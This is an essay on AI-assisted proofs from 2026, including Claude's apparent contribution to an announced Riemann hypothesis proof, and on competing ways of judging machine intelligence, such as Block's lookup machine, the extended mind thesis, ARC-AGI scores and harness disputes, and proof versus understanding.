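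His main example of an idea from Claude starts with an argument by Sergei Stepanov. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for "function fields", where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts the solutions of an equation by building a polynomial that is zero at every solution. If the polynomial has degree D and is zero M times over at each of N solutions, then

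N × M ≤ D, so N ≤ D/M.

For example, (x − 2)³ has a zero repeated three times at x = 2. If D is 1,000, ordinary zeros limit the number of solutions to 1,000, while zeros repeated 20 times would limit it to 50. Derivatives show how many times a zero is repeated, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative.

Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another of a different kind. Each lift in a chain stands in for one repetition of a zero. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about 1,000 for the primes up to a million. Alpöge says this suggestion in particular would astonish other mathematicians. If his account is right, Claude transferred an old strategy to a setting that lacked its central device, which is more than applying a known method to new numbers.

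The account comes from an Anthropic employee writing about an Anthropic model, and readers can't tell from a four-page note how many other hints he gave. But he also had good reason to take the credit himself, and he gave much of it to Claude.

### Certain, but not yet understood

The rest of the argument is clearer in outline. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides it into one hard estimate and two steps that mathematicians understand well. The estimate uses the long chains of theta lifts and other advanced tools from number theory to put an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. Analysis then shows that a zero to the right of the line with real part ½ would break this limit. Finally, because the zeros come in mirror pairs (a zero with real part 0.3 would need a partner with real part 0.7), ruling out zeros on the right also rules them out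 on the left.

Much of the proof relies on known tools. After a very early look, Tao wrote that it appeared to use the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands programme, a set of deep connections between number theory and symmetry. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

Zador goes further in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* and judges, from what experts know so far, that existing kinds of mathematics were enough for the proof. Zador is not a mathematician and relied on an automatic analysis of which fields the steps belong to. Such an analysis can show that a proof joins distant fields, but it cannot detect a new idea expressed in familiar terms. Zador also recalls Tao saying in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection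 between existing areas. Even if Zador is right, the proof may contain a new connection of this kind.

The Lean certificate does not show whether the proof is original, because a copied proof would also pass Lean's check. To judge originality, someone has to identify the main ideas and look for them in earlier work. Number theorists could do this for the unit distance problem because the argument fits in a few pages and uses theorems they knew. They cannot yet do so for the Riemann proof. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline reads as if "written by an insane person" and that only the Lean proof made it worth taking seriously.

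The length of the code doesn't show how many ideas it contains. Alpöge has admitted that the code is full of junk, according to *« C’était une blague »* (2026), Le Fil IA's French report on his later statement. Formal proofs also spell out steps that a mathematician would skip, and a single idea may produce millions of routine lines. Gowers's measure would count only the hints, not the junk or routine steps, but nobody can write down the hints before understanding the proof.

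Alpöge may not fully understand it either, and the number theorist Brian Conrad called releasing a proof in that state "frankly completely outrageous". The number theorist Persiflage (2026) disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, comparing the discovery to finding the right book in a library that contains every possible text. He later conceded that this made Alpöge sound too passive, and that he did not know how to judge the achievement. The comparison also shows that "retrieval" can explain little, because finding a correct proof in a library of every possible book, nearly all of them nonsense, is as hard as writing it.

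The Riemann proof weakens one explanation of earlier successes, that models had merely picked out the easiest problems from long lists. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of very capable AI. But Alpöge guided the work, so the result is evidence of what a model and an expert can do together, whereas the model that produced the unit distance proof received only the problem.

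Mathematicians have begun to simplify the argument. In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, published on 2 December, Holtz (2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from an estimate about primes, building on a simplification by Sernau and an explanation by Rubinstein. The derivation does not prove the central arithmetic bound, which is the part of the argument that depends on the chains of theta lifts and is most likely to contain any new idea from Claude.

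## What the evidence implies for judging a system's intelligence

The proofs of 2026 show that AI systems can do more than repeat finished answers. They do not settle how intelligent the systems are, because people mean different things by intelligence. Some judge a system by its results, others by how it gets them, how much material it learned from, or whether it understands what it has found. With a combined system such as ChatGPT with Wolfram, people also disagree about which part to credit.

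### Results and the process behind them

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart. A more general version defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that meets this definition but has "the intelligence of a toaster".

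The machine's programmers write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line, so any clever pun it makes is one a programmer thought of. After each reply, it searches again for conversations that match everything so far.

Nobody could build Block's machine. He supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that a conversation contains 100 of them, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition fails if a counterexample is logically possible. His example is therefore enough to show that the process matters as well as the results, but because the machine can't be built, no real chatbot works like it.

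*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence. The disagreement matters less than it seems for real systems, because they can store only a finite number of answers. Altered problems can therefore show that a system relies on stored answers, without anyone inspecting the network.

Another of Block's examples fits ChatGPT with Wolfram better. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant play is only a copy of theirs. GPT-4 was almost in Jones's position when it queried Wolfram Alpha about sphere packing, because Wolfram Alpha returned the density and GPT-4 only had to subtract it from 1. But Jones's trick works because the two games are identical. Wolfram's software cannot process a word problem directly, so the model has to translate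 it, and it has nobody to copy the translation from.

If engineers built a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems, Block would regard its intelligence as its own. He admits that he cannot say exactly what "richness" of processing intelligence requires, so his argument rules out pure lookup but does not show where intelligence begins. Wolfram's integration algorithm, for example, produces results its programmers never saw, though few people would call it intelligent.

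People also repeat what they have memorized. Block mentions a person with a photographic memory who could hold a brilliant philosophical conversation from a script by philosophers. A child who recites that 7 × 8 is 56 is also recalling a stored answer. We still consider people intelligent because they can do other things as well, and a fair judge would not hold recitation against a language model that can also do other things.

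### Too many sums to store

Arithmetic shows why pure lookup fails to explain how real systems work. There are 9 × 10^9 ten-digit whole numbers, so there are 8.1 × 10^19 ordered pairs of them to add. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion (1.5 × 10^13) tokens. Even if every token were a different complete sum, that text would cover only one pair in 5.4 million. A text a hundred times longer would cover one in 54,000. Storing just the answers to all the pairs would fill about 350 million one-terabyte disks.

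Suppose a model without tools correctly adds 90 out of 100 randomly chosen pairs of ten-digit numbers. Stored answers can explain almost none of its success. Guessing cannot explain it either, because the possible sums range from 2 billion to nearly 20 billion.

The argument is compatible with stored procedures. Column addition needs a table with only 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with and without a carried 1. The entry for 6 and 9 without a carry, for example, gives 5 and carries 1. Anyone can add any two ten-digit numbers by using the table ten times, from right to left, without looking up the whole sum.

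A model may have learned such a procedure from the many textbooks that explain it, or training may have produced a different one, as it did in the small network that Nanda and colleagues found adding numbers using angles. The count of possible sums doesn't show which procedure a model uses. A pocket calculator also adds by a procedure rather than by looking up whole sums, so passing this test is not much of an achievement by itself.

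### The model or the whole system

In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) challenge the assumption that thinking happens only inside the head. They start with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination but about 300 on the screen with a button, including the time to choose the button. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if people would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, they should also call it thinking when part of it happens on a screen.

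Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs. In their example, Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook he always carries. They say Otto believed the museum was there before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it. Brie Gertler separates this more contentious claim from the claim about processing, which could apply to a calculator that someone always carries and consistently uses.

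Wolfram's software contains both kinds of aid. Its integration function does processing, while its livestock figures are more like entries in Otto's notebook.

Some critics object that a tool is too easy to remove, so only the abilities a person always has should count. Clark and Chalmers reply that reliable access is what matters, and that the brain also loses abilities temporarily, for instance in sleep. Other critics say that marks in a notebook, unlike thoughts, have meaning only because people interpret them. Others say that the brain stays in control whatever tools it uses.

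The 2023 plug-in did badly by the standard of reliable access. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook, gets information from it easily and trusts it automatically. GPT-4 often did not call Wolfram Alpha when it should have, and many of its calls failed. Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would usually fail their conditions for belief. A tool that a model has learned to use during training and can always call comes much closer to meeting them.

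Even then, their argument cannot show that ChatGPT thinks, because it starts from a person who undoubtedly has a mind and addresses only how far that mind extends. Whether ChatGPT has a mind at all is part of the dispute.

Credit for the whole system also doesn't pass automatically to each part. Jones and the two grandmasters play excellent chess together, and removing a grandmaster would ruin the performance, but Jones is still not a genius. Clark and Chalmers write of spreading "epistemic credit", which suggests dividing it according to what each part does.

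People usually judge a student with a calculator and Wikipedia by what the student contributes. If the student finds the density of mercury online, writes the right equation and calculates the result, a teacher will give credit for choosing the fact and the equation but not for the long division. If the student finds the complete solution online, the teacher will give credit only for finding it. In an exam where everyone has the same calculator, differences in marks mostly reflect what the students did themselves.

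Whether to judge the model alone or with its tool also depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a correct integral should judge ChatGPT and Wolfram together, but predicting how the model will do with a different tool requires testing the model on its own. On Davis and Aaronson's problems, GPT-4 scored about the same with either plug-in, and o1-preview scored far higher, apparently with neither, which suggests that the model was the main limit.

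### How much a system needs to learn from

François Chollet, a French AI researcher, proposed in 2019 measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Two systems may play a game equally well, but if one needed ten practice games and the other ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. Skill counts for less if it comes from vast amounts of data or from rules that programmers wrote.

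Wolfram's software adds a great deal of skill to ChatGPT but almost no intelligence in this sense, because the software does not learn from a conversation. GPT-4 also learned little from its calls to the software, and could repeat a mistake soon after receiving an error message.

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. A few pairs of grids show a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so a remembered answer is useless. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying many combinations of hand-written operations. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

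The third test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too similar.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets only 25% of the credit for a level (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026). In March 2026, leading AI systems scored below 1%. The table shows a selection of later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

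| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Smaller systems have advanced too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 contest for programs that run without internet access. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using a single graphics card. It tested ideas about each game a few actions at a time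 and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out. It was not trained on the test games.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores started another dispute about what counts as part of a system. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard test software, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own set-up, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the result to this surrounding software, or harness.

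That goes too far. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar settings tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that score was so low that tripling it would still leave it far below 99.9%. The settings also give the model no information about the games. Chollet, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects software made specially for the test. Keeping one's earlier reasoning is ordinary memory, which people who play these games also have.

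In a separate run, GPT-6 Astra could also write and execute programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such tools. But GPT-6 Astra deserves more of the credit for its results than GPT-4 does for integrals it solved with Wolfram, because it wrote the programs itself, while GPT-4 called a function that Wolfram's staff had written.

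A perfect score shows efficient learning only in the sense that the model needs little experience of a new game. With OpenAI's set-up, GPT-6 Astra used about half as many actions on average as the median person who completed the level, and fewer on 96% of levels. But the score doesn't count everything the model learned beforehand, or its reasoning and tool calls during the game.

A task meant to be new to a model may resemble ones it met in training. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that models had already seen huge numbers of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, perhaps generated by other models. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched the numbers in a puzzle to colours such as green and magenta, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. This earlier training makes the very high scores on the first two tests weaker evidence of efficient learning.

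A stricter test would limit the training data as well. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small model he trained from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, with the solutions to the test puzzles hidden. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. He argues that even ARC-AGI-1, the oldest version, remains unsolved if the goal is to learn from little data.

People do well on that measure. Someone who reads 200 words a minute for three hours a day gets through about 260 million words in 20 years, while Llama 3's training text was more than 40,000 times as long. A defender of the models can answer that evolution prepared people's brains, and that people have years of experience seeing and handling objects, which the ARC-AGI tests take for granted. However, the median person now takes more actions per game than GPT-6 Astra, and would earn roughly a quarter of the credit if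 the model's action count became the baseline.

Chollet's definition also differs from what most people want to know about a mathematician, which is what they can prove rather than how much they had to study. GPT-5.6 Sol rates very differently by these two standards. OpenAI says the model solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about covering every edge of a network exactly twice with closed loops, but in the same month its developers were puzzled by its low score on simple games. *ARC-AGI-3* offers the explanation that reasoning models do best where they have broad knowledge and a program can check their answers exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions, so success there may not carry over to other fields.

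### A new kind of library

Some researchers think that asking how intelligent a language model is rests on a mistaken assumption. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare such models to writing, print, libraries and markets, which let people use what others have learned. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants through a machine. People, by contrast, can act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in, and choose new goals.

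This describes the 2023 version of ChatGPT with Wolfram quite well. The model had learned from other people's text, and the tool applied rules and data that Wolfram's staff had prepared. A user who asked for an integral benefited from the work of generations of mathematicians and programmers.

New theorems are harder to fit into this account. Farrell and colleagues did hope that models would reveal unnoticed connections between fields, and the use of number fields to solve a problem about points in the plane is such a connection. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, argues that mathematicians should take pride as a community when a model produces a new idea. He finds support in the credit Buckmaster gave Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa for the ideas behind the Euler result.

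Human mathematicians also rely on earlier work, so this reliance does not distinguish models from people. Hadamard needed Riemann's ideas to prove the prime number theorem, yet nobody regards his proof as mere retrieval. Printing presses and catalogues, by contrast, have never produced a proof that was not already in the material they reproduce or list. If every new theorem counts as transmission because its parts are old, then human mathematics is transmission too, and the theory identifies nothing specific to models.

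Farrell and colleagues also predict that models will be least accurate in situations that are rare in their training data or entirely new. GPT-4's trouble with addition in base 9 fits this prediction, but models' solutions to famous open problems do not. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the theory concentrates on models that imitate text and learn from human ratings. Reinforcement learning with checked answers can reward a solution that no person has written.

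The ARC-AGI-3 results also pose a difficulty for the theory, because the games require some of the abilities that Farrell and colleagues attribute only to people and other animals. GPT-6 Astra explored unfamiliar games, wrote down their rules and used them to plan. The games are very simple worlds, though, where the same action always has the same effect and there is a fixed way to win.

The theory is more convincing about motives. *AI as Social Technology* calls it a category error to think that these models are turning into agents with motives of their own. Proofs do not refute this, because people chose the unit distance problem and the Riemann hypothesis and told the models to work on them. People easily meet the standard of choosing their own problems, since even small children choose what to investigate. But this standard measures independence more than mathematical ability, because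 a mathematician who works all year on a problem that someone else chose is no less intelligent for it.

### Answers and understanding

Mathematicians have raised a different objection to the successes of 2026. De Toffoli and Duede compare OpenAI's result on fluids to 42, the computer's answer to life, the universe and everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. They admit that OpenAI provided much more than a bare answer, but they think a real solution must be both a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, and an intelligible one, which lets people grasp why the theorem is true and use its ideas elsewhere.

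In the past, proof and understanding usually came together, because nobody could write a very long logical proof without understanding its main ideas. AI now makes it possible to have such a proof without that understanding. De Toffoli and Duede point out that understanding without a complete proof is also harmful. William Thurston had deep insights into the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, but other mathematicians complained that his incomplete proofs could block progress in the field.

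Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, similarly argues from experience that AI solutions are often cryptic and needlessly complicated, even when they are correct and contain important new ideas. Making sense of one can be long, unpleasant work that brings less credit than the original discovery. He contrasts this with Maryna Viazovska's solution to a problem he had tried to solve for years. He welcomed her solution because it opened up new work for him and others.

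These essays are convincing about what mathematicians need, but they are less informative about the intelligence of the system that found the proof. Cohn gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki's published proof of the abc conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. Other mathematicians have not been able to follow the proof fully. Cohn supposes for the sake of argument that it is valid, in which case it would be a magnificent personal achievement, though it has done little for mathematics. An AI system that finds a valid but unreadable proof could likewise be very capable but of little help to mathematicians.

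A better test of a system's own understanding is whether it can apply an idea to a new problem and notice when a result makes no sense. GPT-4 with plug-ins often failed this test, for example when it accepted that a straight tunnel would save an airliner no time. GPT-5.4 Pro did better with primitive sets. It proved two related conjectures in separate runs, although people generalized the method.

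De Toffoli and Duede add that, besides solving problems, mathematicians invent concepts, build theories, ask new questions and teach. The famous results of 2026 are weak evidence about these other abilities, because they answered existing questions. Most people who are good at mathematics would also do poorly by this standard, since few of them ever introduce a concept that others adopt.

People do not fully pass a strict test of understanding either. Students apply formulas they cannot explain, and researchers rely on theorems whose proofs they have never read. Cohn describes human knowledge as a patchwork with enormous gaps, even when people work together, and expects AI's knowledge to have gaps as well. He also doubts that anyone can gain deep understanding by passively absorbing what others have found.
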